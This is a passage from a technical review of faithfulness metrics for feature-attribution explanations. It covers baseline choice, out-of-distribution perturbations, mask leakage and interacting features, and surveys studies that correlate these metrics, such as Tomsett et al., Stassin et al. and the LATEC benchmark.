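Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight metrics in this way. All eight make their comparison inputs by altering only some features of x. They differ in which features they alter, but each needs an operation that stands in for removing a feature, and evaluators often use the same one for all of them, such as setting pixels to black. The metrics differ mostly in what they then do with the model's response.

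Under the framework's conditions, a metric may use only two numbers from the model, f(x) and f(x′). The original score f(x) is the same for every explanation of a given output, so all of a metric's information about the model's reliance on particular features comes from f(x′). If the f(x′) values are misleading, squaring, averaging or correlating them will not correct them. The framework excludes metrics that change the model itself, such as ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features.

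Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, make a similar complaint about pixel flipping, insertion and deletion, iterative feature removal and infidelity. These metrics all generate synthetic inputs without checking whether those inputs resemble the model's training data.

### A model with two features

An invented model shows what one bad comparison input can do:

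- f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 5 × max(0, 1 − x₂)

In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 4 and x₂ lies between 1 and 2. The second term is zero whenever x₂ is at least 1, so the output equals x₁ on every training example. The task is to explain the output at (2, 1), which is 2. In one explanation the important feature is x₁, and in the other it is x₂.

Suppose the evaluator removes a feature by setting it to zero. Removing x₁ gives f(0, 1) = 0, a drop of 2. Removing x₂ gives f(2, 0) = −3, a drop of 5, because the model receives a value of x₂ that never occurs in the training data. Removing both gives f(0, 0) = −5. The table compares these results with those from replacing x₂ with 1.5, a value from its training range, while still setting x₁ to zero. For the correlation, the named feature has an attribution of 1 and the other has 0.

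| Metric | "x₁", with x₂ set to 0 | "x₂", with x₂ set to 0 | "x₁", with x₂ set to 1.5 | "x₂", with x₂ set to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | −0.75 | −2.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

All four metrics rank "x₂" first with the zero baseline and "x₁" first with the other baseline. A developer who ran only one version would see a unanimous result either way.

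With only two features, all four metrics favor the feature whose removal leaves the lower output, so their results depend on a single comparison, whether f(0, 1) or f(2, 0) is smaller. Real inputs have many more features, so the metrics can differ more, but they will still err together if the model responds strangely to the removal of one particular feature.

The coefficient of 5 is also arbitrary. The training data contain no example with x₂ below 1, so any other coefficient would have fitted them equally well. Yet the coefficient affects which explanation the metrics agree on. If it were below 2, all four would rank "x₁" higher even with the zero baseline.

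### Inputs unlike the training data

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, loses when features are removed. The network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%.

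A tenth of the pixels evidently holds enough information to classify most of the images, so lost information cannot explain most of the original collapse in accuracy. Much of the collapse probably occurred because the altered images looked unlike the training images. However, the retrained networks may have learned to use the remaining pixels differently, so the experiment does not show exactly how much each cause contributed.

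Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

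In the formula that generated the data for this second result, all 16 features share a noise term. A least-squares fit gives weight to the uninformative features because they help it subtract that noise from the informative ones, so removing them damages the fitted model. The ranking that Hooker and colleagues treat as correct shows which features are informative about the label, not which ones the model relies on. Unfamiliar inputs are a real problem, but some of what looks like an artifact here occurs because the model depends on the removed features.

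Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to unfamiliar inputs for a different reason. They imagine a language model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To test an explanation, the evaluator replaces the word with a placeholder token that never appeared in that training. Every score then depends on the model's output for the placeholder. The model cannot have learned this output from the sentiment data, so it comes largely from the model's starting state and from training settings such as the random seed. The coefficient in the two-feature model is likewise not determined by the training data.

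The way an evaluator removes words affects how far a model's accuracy falls. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two text-classification datasets, then removed random words in five ways and measured the drop in accuracy. On film-review sentences, replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the placeholder did. The gap between methods almost vanished when they trained BERT on inputs with words missing, which made such inputs familiar to the model.

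Hase and colleagues compared faithfulness scores on ordinary models and on models trained on inputs with missing words. For each model, a random search tried many rationales and kept the one that scored best. On every dataset in their main comparison, the best comprehensiveness score was worse for the models trained with missing words, by up to 24 points. The best sufficiency score was worse by about 17 points on one dataset and changed little on the others. They explain that a model's confidence is easier to push towards 0 or 1 when inputs are unfamiliar, which makes good scores on both metrics easier to reach. This is fairly direct evidence that one property of the comparison inputs, their unfamiliarity, can improve two metrics at once. Some of the gap could also reflect a real difference in how the two kinds of model use words, since they were trained differently.

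Even on simple tasks, a classifier can be highly confident about nonsense inputs. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that a classifier of handwritten digits may assign 91% confidence to an image of random noise. Qiu, Yang and colleagues argue that such overconfidence biases the usual faithfulness indicator, and propose giving less weight to outputs on images that look unlike the training set.

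### The choice of baseline value

A baseline value is supposed to represent the absence of a feature, but a model still processes a black square as part of the image. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of the squares. Across many images, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as mazes and cartons. Once a quarter of an image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

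They went on to show what the bias does to a common faithfulness test, in which the evaluator blacks out the regions an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. They tested four sets of explanations on ResNet-50:

- LIME explanations of the network itself
- LIME explanations of the same kind of network trained from a different random seed
- LIME explanations of a vision transformer, a different kind of network
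- random explanations

All four changed the predictions at about the same rate. The random explanations would have passed any cutoff that the network's own explanations passed, so these failures resemble the shared artifact described earlier.

A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches, so an evaluator can leave patches out without filling the gaps. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer's predictions changed fastest if they removed the patches its own explanations ranked highest, and changed little if they followed random explanations or those from ResNet-50. The test distinguished good explanations from bad ones once the removal method suited the model.

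A general collapse of this kind improves comprehensiveness and deletion area but worsens sufficiency, because a falling score counts in an explanation's favour on the first two and against it on the third. If a model fails on nearly every masked image, poor explanations will tend to pass the removal tests and good ones will tend to fail the sufficiency test. Sufficiency could expose the problem if the developer treats its low scores as a warning about the test and doesn't discard it as an outlier. The two-feature model gives no such warning, because its strange response is specific to x₂ and improves both the comprehensiveness and the sufficiency of "x₂".

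The baseline can also determine which attribution methods score best, even when the model is linear. In such a model, setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, while adding random noise changes it by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's original value. Suppose one feature has weight 1 and value 10, and another has weight 3 and value 1. Zeroing the first changes the output by 10 and zeroing the second changes it by 3, but the same noise changes the output three times as much when added to the second feature as when added to the first.

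*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. With a zero baseline, the methods that achieve the best possible deletion score include Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion, which measures importance by covering parts of the input. With a uniform-noise baseline, the best methods are two that use the model's gradients without multiplying them by the input. Under each baseline, the same methods are also optimal for insertion, so the two metrics agree perfectly on which methods are best. But the best methods differ between the baselines, so if both metrics favour RISE under one baseline, their agreement mainly reflects the choice of baseline.

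On ResNet-50, Picard and colleagues found that changing the baseline substantially reordered the deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods, while insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 baselines. Insertion starts from an emptied image, and 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training set, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images that were not far from it. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion rewards whichever method most quickly makes the image resemble the training data, and that this is why its rankings hardly depend on the baseline. If so, the stability of those rankings is an artifact of starting from unfamiliar images and shouldn't count in insertion's favour.

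None of the existing baselines tested both removed information well and kept images close to the training data. With most baselines, the network still confidently predicted particular classes when the whole image had been replaced, which should have left it no reason to prefer any class.

Many explanation methods remove features in the same way as the metrics used to evaluate them. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how LIME and SHAP, for example, query the model on inputs with some features replaced by fixed values, known as a baseline. Manna and Sett warn that a metric that removes features in order of importance may then mostly measure how similar the explanation method is to the metric. If several metrics share a baseline with the method being tested, their agreement is even weaker evidence of faithfulness.

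### Information in the shape of the mask

Removing pixels can also add information, because the outline of the removed area may reveal what was there. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a task in which a model must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object's pixels. If the evaluator blacks these out and retrains the model, the new model can use the position of the black patch to classify the image. Its accuracy stays high, so the attribution method gets a bad score even though it marked the right pixels.

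They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the evaluator removed, and x′ the altered image. Then

- I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The last term offsets the second to the extent that the mask cannot be recovered from the altered image. A constant fill colour makes the mask easy to recover, so the last term is close to zero and the score includes nearly all of the mask's class information.

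Rong and colleagues tested how much information masks carry by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy using masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% using the full images. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) accepts that masks leak information about the class and treats this as a general weakness of tests that mask their inputs.

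In these experiments, the leak made two rankings of the same methods disagree. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. Leaked information keeps accuracy high after removal, which counts against a method when the most important pixels are removed first and in its favour when the least important are. The variant whose masks supported almost 80% accuracy ranked worst of four related methods in the first test and best in the second. Across all eight methods, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01.

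Replacing the constant colour with a slightly noisy blend of neighbouring pixels, which makes the mask harder to see, raised the correlation to 0.61. Without retraining, the same change raised it from 0.01 to 0.58. Leakage in the strict sense is a less convincing explanation for this second result, because a model that has never trained on masked images could not have learned what the masks mean. Such a model can still respond to the pattern of a mask, as ResNet-50 did when it predicted crossword puzzles, and a blended fill also makes the images less unfamiliar.

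Agreement went from none to substantial because the fill changed, while the attribution methods and the dataset stayed the same. Agreement between two tests can therefore depend as much on how the evaluator removes pixels as on the explanations. The higher figure doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, since both tests use the new fill and would share any fault in it. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because one order of removal may test how well a method identifies irrelevant pixels and the other how well it identifies relevant ones.

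### Interacting and redundant features

Interacting features cause problems even when every comparison input is realistic. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the log-odds (a transformed probability) that a loan applicant will default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together. Past missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the application.

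Removing only the short history lowers the score by 4, because the joint penalty needs both of its factors. Removing only the missed payments lowers it by 3. Comprehensiveness therefore ranks "short history" above "missed payments" as a one-factor explanation. Sufficiency reverses the ranking, because missed payments alone still add 3 and a short history alone adds nothing.

If the penalty of 4 instead applied when either factor was present, both metrics' rankings would reverse. Removing the short history would change nothing, because heavy credit use would keep the penalty in place, so the short history's comprehensiveness score would be zero. But keeping only the short history would still add the full 4, more than the missed payments add, so sufficiency would rank it above them.

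When the evaluator removes one feature at a time, infidelity, faithfulness correlation and comprehensiveness all rely on the same information. All three would miss a pair of redundant features, and their agreement that neither feature mattered would be worthless. Redundancy is probably common in images. Hooker and colleagues suggest that it explains why their retrained networks performed so well with a tenth of the pixels, and they note that accuracy might not fall until an entire set of redundant features is removed.

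Changing the baseline does not solve this problem. The loan applications in the example could all be real, and the model's outputs correctly show what it does. The metrics give different results because they measure different things about factors that have no separate effects.

### Whether the off-data response is an error

A defender of the zero baseline could say something similar about the two-feature model. The function does return −3 at (2, 0), and setting x₂ to zero does lower the output more than setting x₁ to zero.

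Hooker and colleagues argued that one cannot tell whether a drop in performance comes from missing information or from a shift in the kind of input. Hase and colleagues oppose testing explanations on inputs unlike the model's training data, but they reply that the cause of a drop is clear for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed the output. A model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

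So "x₂" may be a faithful explanation of something, because it is the correct answer to the question "Which feature, if set to zero, would lower this output most?" That could matter a great deal if the live system fills in zero whenever x₂ is missing from a record. "x₁" is the correct answer when the question is which feature the output follows on data like the training data.

Hase and colleagues still object, arguing that someone who hears that a feature was important expects to learn how the model came to treat it as evidence, and does not expect the answer to depend on the random seed. They call an explanation that conveys something else "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg. The dispute is then about what the explanation claims about the model's behaviour, rather than the behaviour itself. The model's response to off-data inputs is misleading when used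 as evidence for a claim about ordinary data, and readers cannot tell from the metric's score which claim the evaluator had in mind.

A baseline from inside the training range can also be the wrong choice. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo explain a loan refusal by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, and they illustrate the procedure with a very favourable one. Shanklin and colleagues examine this procedure and argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the refusal notice has to explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved, and should show applicants where they fell short. Both profiles could belong to real people, and the choice between them depends on the purpose of the notice.

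### Metrics with different targets

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why metrics for the same property might disagree. People may have rival conceptions of the property, they may share a conception but specify it differently for different uses, or they may agree on exactly what to measure but estimate it with imperfect procedures. In the last case, checking whether the procedures converge is a sensible way to validate them because the target is fixed.

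They conclude that most of the disagreement among these metrics comes from different specifications. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that only a definite claim can be accurate. Attributions and rationales don't make definite claims. A rationale could mean that the prediction depends on the marked words, or that the marked words are enough to support it. An attribution could be a forecast of how the score will change, a ranking, or only a selection of the top few features. Each metric is based on one of these readings. Their account is not exhaustive, since they allow that some choices, including the baseline, may be matters of specification in one setting and of measurement error in another.

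Their proof that metrics can reverse one another's rankings shows that the readings differ. It uses a model with four features, each either 0 or 1, and an input where all four are 1 and the score is 20. Setting the features to 0 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The proof compares three attributions, and each attribution's rationale is its two highest-ranked features.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
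|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each metric. The one with perfect infidelity does worst on the other two, because it matches every single-feature change exactly but the two features it ranks highest produce almost none of the model's score by themselves. The model is fairly ordinary in that turning a feature on never lowers its score. All three metrics use the same zero baseline and are computed exactly, so neither a better way of removing features nor a larger sample would make them agree. The proof does not show how often such reversals happen in practice.

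Triangulation assumes that the methods measure the same thing, and the earlier calculations about unanimous passes treated every pass as evidence about the same claim. If comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on a rationale, and sufficiency tests whether the rationale is enough to produce the prediction, then a pass on each supports a different claim. A pass on one may still indirectly support the other claim if rationales that meet one standard usually meet the other, but that has to be shown for the model in question.

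Agreement across different targets does show that the verdict is robust to the choice of target. This is useful to a developer who cannot predict how readers will interpret an explanation. Subhash and colleagues point out that a loan applicant needs a list with no irrelevant factors, while a scientist looking for new leads may prefer a few false ones to a missed discovery. An explanation that does well under several readings is safer to give to both. But the verdict can still depend on the choice of baseline. In the two-feature model, "x₂" did well under every reading the four metrics represent, then lost under all of them when the evaluator changed one replacement value.

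Researchers do not always distinguish these kinds of robustness. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces an attribution method for images and reports favourable results on removal-based metrics, including ROAD, a test designed to reduce mask leakage. It also reports three measures of how well the attributions coincide with the object in the picture, and describes the combined results as a "triangulated empirical case" for improved faithfulness. The ROAD result helps that case because it makes mask leakage a less likely explanation of the other removal scores. The location measures remove no pixels and so avoid the artifacts of removal, but they measure how well attributions match the object's position, regardless of what the model used to recognise it.

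## Correlation studies of attribution metrics

Researchers can measure agreement among metrics without knowing any correct explanations, by scoring the same attributions with several metrics and correlating the results. Since 2019, several groups have done this, mostly with image classifiers.

Researchers can compute the correlation between two metrics across images or across attribution methods. In the first case, they take one attribution method, score its explanations of thousands of images with both metrics, and check whether the explanations that do well on one also do well on the other. In the second, they average each method's scores over all the images and check whether the two metrics rank the methods in the same order. Two metrics can rank the methods in the same order even when their scores for individual images are almost unrelated.

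### Four attribution methods and an edge detector

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, carried out the first of these studies. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and explained its outputs on all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods:

- sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient at each pixel
- gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value
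- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer
- DeepSHAP, the variant of DeepLIFT mentioned earlier

They added a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a photograph. Edge maps look much like real attributions, but the filter ignores the network, so it would produce the same map for any network.

The first metric removes pixels one at a time, most relevant first, and averages the fall in the model's score over the first 100 of 1,024 pixels. It is nearly the same as averaged comprehensiveness, and higher is better. The second removes the least relevant pixels first, so a smaller fall is better. The third replaces single pixels and correlates the resulting falls with the pixels' attributions, which amounts to faithfulness correlation with subsets of size one. The researchers filled removed pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or random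 colours. The table gives the correlations across images, using the mean fill unless otherwise noted.

| Pair of metrics | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first: random fill and mean fill | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Single-pixel correlation and most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel correlation and least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
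| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The first row compares two versions of one metric that remove the same pixels in the same order and differ only in what they fill them with. Their correlations are the most consistently high, but the difference in fill alone lowers them to between 0.57 and 0.77. The second row compares metrics with different formulas, whose correlations range from 0.00 to 0.34. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics do not, in general, measure the same quantity.

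The last two rows are easy to misread because a low score is good when the least relevant pixels are removed first. The correlations appear to use the raw scores. If so, the slightly negative values in the third row indicate weak agreement, and the positive values in the fourth indicate disagreement. DeepSHAP's 0.77 would mean that the images where it did well on one deletion test were mostly those where it did badly on the other.

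The images themselves are a likely cause. On some photographs the model's score falls easily whichever pixels the evaluator removes, and a large fall counts for an explanation on one test and against it on the other. Two other results fit this account. When the evaluator removed the most relevant pixels first, the scores of the four attribution methods were correlated across images (0.47 to 0.67 on average), although the methods produce quite different maps. Frog pictures also tended to score better than other classes on one deletion test and worse on the other. Differences between images probably also explain part of the correlation in the first row, so even 0.57 to 0.77 may overstate how far the two versions agree about the explanations.

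Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether each metric ranks the methods consistently from one image to the next. They treated each image as a rater who ranks the methods, and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

- alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement between raters) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means random rankings. The highest alpha was 0.48, well below the 0.65 cited as a common minimum. Including the edge detector raised this figure, because the metric ranked it near the bottom fairly consistently. Without it, alpha fell to 0.37. The single-pixel correlation, with the same fill, had an alpha of only 0.04.

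A valid metric can have a low alpha. If gradient × input is more faithful on some images and DeepSHAP on others, a valid metric will rank them differently from image to image. The average ranking is then a poor guide, though, to which explanation to trust for the next image.

A high alpha also does not mean that different metrics agree. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) applied the same test to metrics that remove no pixels. They arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the class to be explained, and measured how much of the attribution fell on the right photographs. On ImageNet, alpha was between 0.49 and 0.85, but the metrics usually ranked the methods differently. B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, did well on precision, the share of positive attribution that falls on the right photographs. It scored close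 to zero on specificity, the share of attribution on the wrong photographs that is negative, because it produces hardly any negative attribution. Fresz and colleagues add that an explanation marking one well-placed pixel could get perfect scores while being almost uninformative.

### A stable ranking with the edge detector near the top

Tomsett and colleagues also ranked the methods by their average scores. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input ranked highest with the mean colour as the fill, and DeepSHAP ranked highest with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, both fills gave the same ranking. A developer who had run only these tests would probably trust the least-relevant-first test more, because its result did not depend on an arbitrary choice of colour.

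That stable ranking put the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition at the top, DeepSHAP third and gradient × input last. On the other metrics, the edge detector had the lowest single-pixel correlation with both fills and usually ranked low when the most relevant pixels were replaced first. These results don't support the idea that the network happened to rely on edges, which would have made the edge map accurate by luck.

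The researchers trace the result to two features of the test. An edge detector gives its lowest values to large areas of even colour, such as a clear sky. Painting over those areas first removes little that a classifier could use, so the score barely falls, whatever the network relies on. Deep Taylor decomposition also gives low values to such areas.

The other feature concerns negative attributions, which gradient × input and DeepSHAP both assign to pixels that count against the predicted class. The test removed the most negative pixels first. Removing evidence against a class should raise its score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so those scores had almost no room to rise. Both methods did worse than random pixel removal over the whole test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower.

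This experiment is a real example of a shared artifact. The two fills agreed because they used the same deletion order, and reversing that order showed that it had caused the error. In Schupbach's terms, trying a second colour eliminated one rival explanation of the edge detector's success, that the first colour had caused it, but did not eliminate the actual explanation, the deletion order.

The study used one small network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable and make no claim about how often they are. Later summaries contain stronger claims. For example, Sarpong and Commey take the study to show that the method one metric ranks highest is "often ranked lowest by another", but results from a single network cannot show that this happens often.

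### Dummy explanations on larger networks

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, comparing 14 metrics, six of them faithfulness metrics, on two networks with ImageNet photographs and one with CIFAR-10. They scored nine attribution methods and three dummy methods: random noise, a Sobel filter, and a smooth bright spot in the middle of the image.

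The study averaged each method's scores over 2,000 images and compared the metrics' rankings of the methods with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of method pairs that two metrics put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 66 for twelve methods.

Stassin and colleagues found no pair of faithfulness metrics with a statistically significant correlation on all three combinations of network and dataset. The largest correlations were between similar metrics. Faithfulness correlation and its single-feature version correlated at 0.82 and 0.73 on the two ImageNet networks. Pixel flipping and selectivity, which correlated at 0.79 on CIFAR-10, both delete parts of the image in order of attribution, pixel flipping by pixels and selectivity by patches. With 12 methods and 15 pairs of metrics to test, a correlation has to reach roughly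 0.6 to be significant, so the tests could have missed moderate agreement.

The baseline value mattered here too, as Picard and colleagues found for deletion. When the evaluators painted removed pixels white, pixel flipping had a correlation of −0.67 with one version of monotonicity, a metric that restores features in order of importance and checks that the model's score keeps rising. When they used random values from the image's own range, the correlation was −0.01. For both metrics, changing the baseline could bring the correlation between the metric's old and new rankings below 0.2.

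A strong disagreement like the −0.67 shows that at least one metric is often wrong, provided there is one correct ranking that both are meant to recover. If a higher score is better on both metrics, −0.67 means that they put 55 of the 66 pairs in opposite orders. Exactly one metric is wrong on each of those 55 pairs, so at least one of them gets 28 or more of the 66 pairs wrong, when tossing a coin would get about 33 wrong. The calculation doesn't identify which metric this is, and it doesn't apply if the two have different targets, as Shanklin and colleagues argue many faithfulness metrics do. Strong agreement doesn't show that either metric is right, since two metrics with a correlation of 1 could have every pair backwards.

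The dummies offer a partial check on whether metrics that agree are right, because none of them is designed to find the pixels that matter to the model. No faithfulness metric ranked all three consistently low. Monotonicity placed the central spot first on one dataset and last on another. Pixel flipping and selectivity agreed closely, yet both made the obvious mistake of giving the random map a good rank on ResNet-50.

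Stassin and colleagues observe that methods with scattered, fine-grained maps usually do best on these metrics, and advise comparing only methods whose maps look alike. Scatter may also explain the random map's success, since random maps are highly scattered and deleting isolated pixels all over a photograph disturbs its texture everywhere. If so, pixel flipping and selectivity agree partly because both are affected by how scattered an attribution is. Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validation is designed to detect this kind of rival trait.

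### Agreement compared with chance

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger benchmark, LATEC. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six stability and three complexity (how concise the explanation is). The researchers applied them to photographs, 3D medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that trace an object's surface). They used three datasets and three networks for each kind of input, for a total of 7,560 combinations.

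Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics agree about a method by comparing the ranks they give it with random ranks. If 17 methods were ranked at random, one method's rank would have a standard deviation of about 4.9. They used Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether the metrics' actual ranks varied significantly less than that. They ran the test for every method on each network and dataset, separately for the three kinds of metric, and counted how often the metrics passed.

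For photographs, agreement among the metrics depended heavily on the attribution method. The metrics agreed better than chance in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which all estimate the same game-theoretic importance values, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (which combines a network's internal activation maps). These figures pool all three kinds of metric, weighted by how many metrics each kind has. The three complexity metrics make up 15% of the 20 metrics and almost always agree, so they could account for more than half of the 27%.

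The faithfulness metrics never agreed better than chance about occlusion. In the benchmark's overall ranking for photographs, the 11 metrics ranked it 2nd, 3rd, 3rd, 5th, 8th, 10th, 12th, 14th, 14th, 15th and 16th. The standard deviation of those ranks is 5.1, slightly more than random ranks would have. On point clouds, the metrics agreed little better than chance about attribution methods in general. For the two networks with 11 applicable methods, the standard deviation of the metrics' ranks averaged 2.9 and 3.0, compared with 3.2 for random ranks. For the third network, with 14 methods, it averaged 3.6, compared with 4.0 for random ranks.

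### Low spread as a sign of trustworthiness

Klein and colleagues object to the common practice of averaging a few metrics and ignoring how much they disagree. They report the average and standard deviation of each method's ranks, and treat a low standard deviation as a sign that the average is trustworthy. Reporting the standard deviation is an improvement because it shows readers that occlusion's middling average hides extreme disagreement. But trusting a low standard deviation assumes that the metrics do not err together, and the paper's own results include cases for and against that assumption.

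The consensus on KernelSHAP is probably right. On photographs, nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked it 13th or lower out of 17. KernelSHAP hides parts of the input at random and fits an importance value for each part to the model's responses. The researchers divided images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches in a photograph of the usual size for these networks, and allowed the method ten samples per explanation. Ten responses cannot determine 196 values, so there is good reason, independent of the metrics, to expect poor explanations. The low ranking applies to KernelSHAP with ten samples and may not hold with thousands.

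For the medical scans, the published ranks for faithfulness correlation, its single-feature version and a third metric, Monotonicity Correlation, are identical for all 17 methods. Six consecutive methods in the table have ranks 3 to 8, in the order listed. Three different formulas are unlikely to produce that pattern by measuring faithfulness. More plausibly, the scores were tied or missing, and the sorting step ranked the methods by their position in a list. Anyone who looked only at the spread would count this as perfect agreement among three metrics.

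### Which metrics agree with which

In an appendix, Klein and colleagues examine why metrics disagree. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion all change pixels step by step in order of attribution, and on photographs they tend to produce similar rankings. So do faithfulness correlation and its single-feature version. All five metrics correlate positively with one another.

Two other metrics, ROAD and Monotonicity Correlation, correlate negatively with the older ones. ROAD replaces pixels with the noisy blend of their neighbours described earlier, which makes the altered images less unfamiliar to the model. Monotonicity Correlation compares the attributions with how uncertain the model's output becomes when the corresponding pixels vary, whereas the older metrics use the fall in the model's score. Klein and colleagues describe both as attempts to correct weaknesses in the older metrics.

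The five older metrics may share an error that the other two correct, or the corrections may fail and the majority may be right. The correlations would look the same in either case. The fact that a metric was designed to correct an error is only weak evidence that it does. ROAD also has its own problems. Klein and colleagues report that without careful tuning of the noise, its scores can all be 0 or all be 1.

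Counting how many metrics agree is a bad way to judge faithfulness because the count depends on which metrics people have published and programmed. Klein and colleagues chose their metrics from widely used software libraries and aimed for variety. Step-by-step pixel removal is an old and simple idea with many published variants, so any average over such a collection counts it several times. Klein and colleagues warn that studies often select metrics with similar mechanisms and similar rankings, which makes their conclusions look better supported than they are.

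The same appendix has an example of the problem Manna and Sett warned about, a metric that favours the explanation method it resembles. Occlusion slides a square over the image and records how far the model's score falls when each region is covered. Region perturbation, a faithfulness metric, replaces whole patches of the image in order of attribution. If the patches are the same size as the square and the square's positions do not overlap, region perturbation repeats occlusion's operations. The sizes differed in the benchmark, but region perturbation still ranked occlusion 3rd, while insertion, deletion and pixel flipping ranked it 12th, 15th and 16th.

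Neither result is obviously wrong. Occlusion gives similar values to all the pixels in a region, so it cannot show which of them matter. Pixel-level metrics therefore rank such coarse maps low, which is appropriate if the user wants pixel-level detail but misleading if the user wants to know which part of the picture matters.

### The complexity metrics

The three complexity metrics agree more closely than any others in the benchmark. On photographs, all three ranked DeepLIFT 2nd, Integrated Gradients 3rd and Expected Gradients 17th. Complexity is a different property from faithfulness, so they do not measure whether an explanation is accurate. Close agreement among metrics is therefore not, by itself, evidence of accuracy.

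Klein and colleagues do not believe the result. The metrics rated the maps from class-activation and attention methods as more complex than most others, but on the page those maps look simpler, with a few compact patches where other methods produce specks all over the image. The reason is in the formulas:

- sparseness measures how unequally the attribution is divided among pixels
- complexity measures the entropy of the attributions, which is high when many pixels have similar shares
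- effective complexity counts the pixels above a threshold

None of the three metrics uses pixel position. Shuffling a map's pixels would turn a compact patch into noise but leave all three scores unchanged. The metrics agree because they all ignore position, and they would agree about as well on shuffled maps.

If low spread indicates trustworthiness, this should be the most trustworthy finding in the benchmark. The researchers rejected it after looking at the maps, which was possible because people can judge simplicity by eye. They can't judge faithfulness that way, so a flaw shared by faithfulness metrics could produce the same unanimity without anyone noticing.

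Other studies only partly reproduce the pattern. Stassin and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 1.0 between sparseness and complexity. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations on tabular data by known amounts and found that both metrics scored the damaged versions better than the intact ones. However, a 2026 study of document-reading models found at most moderate correlations among complexity metrics.

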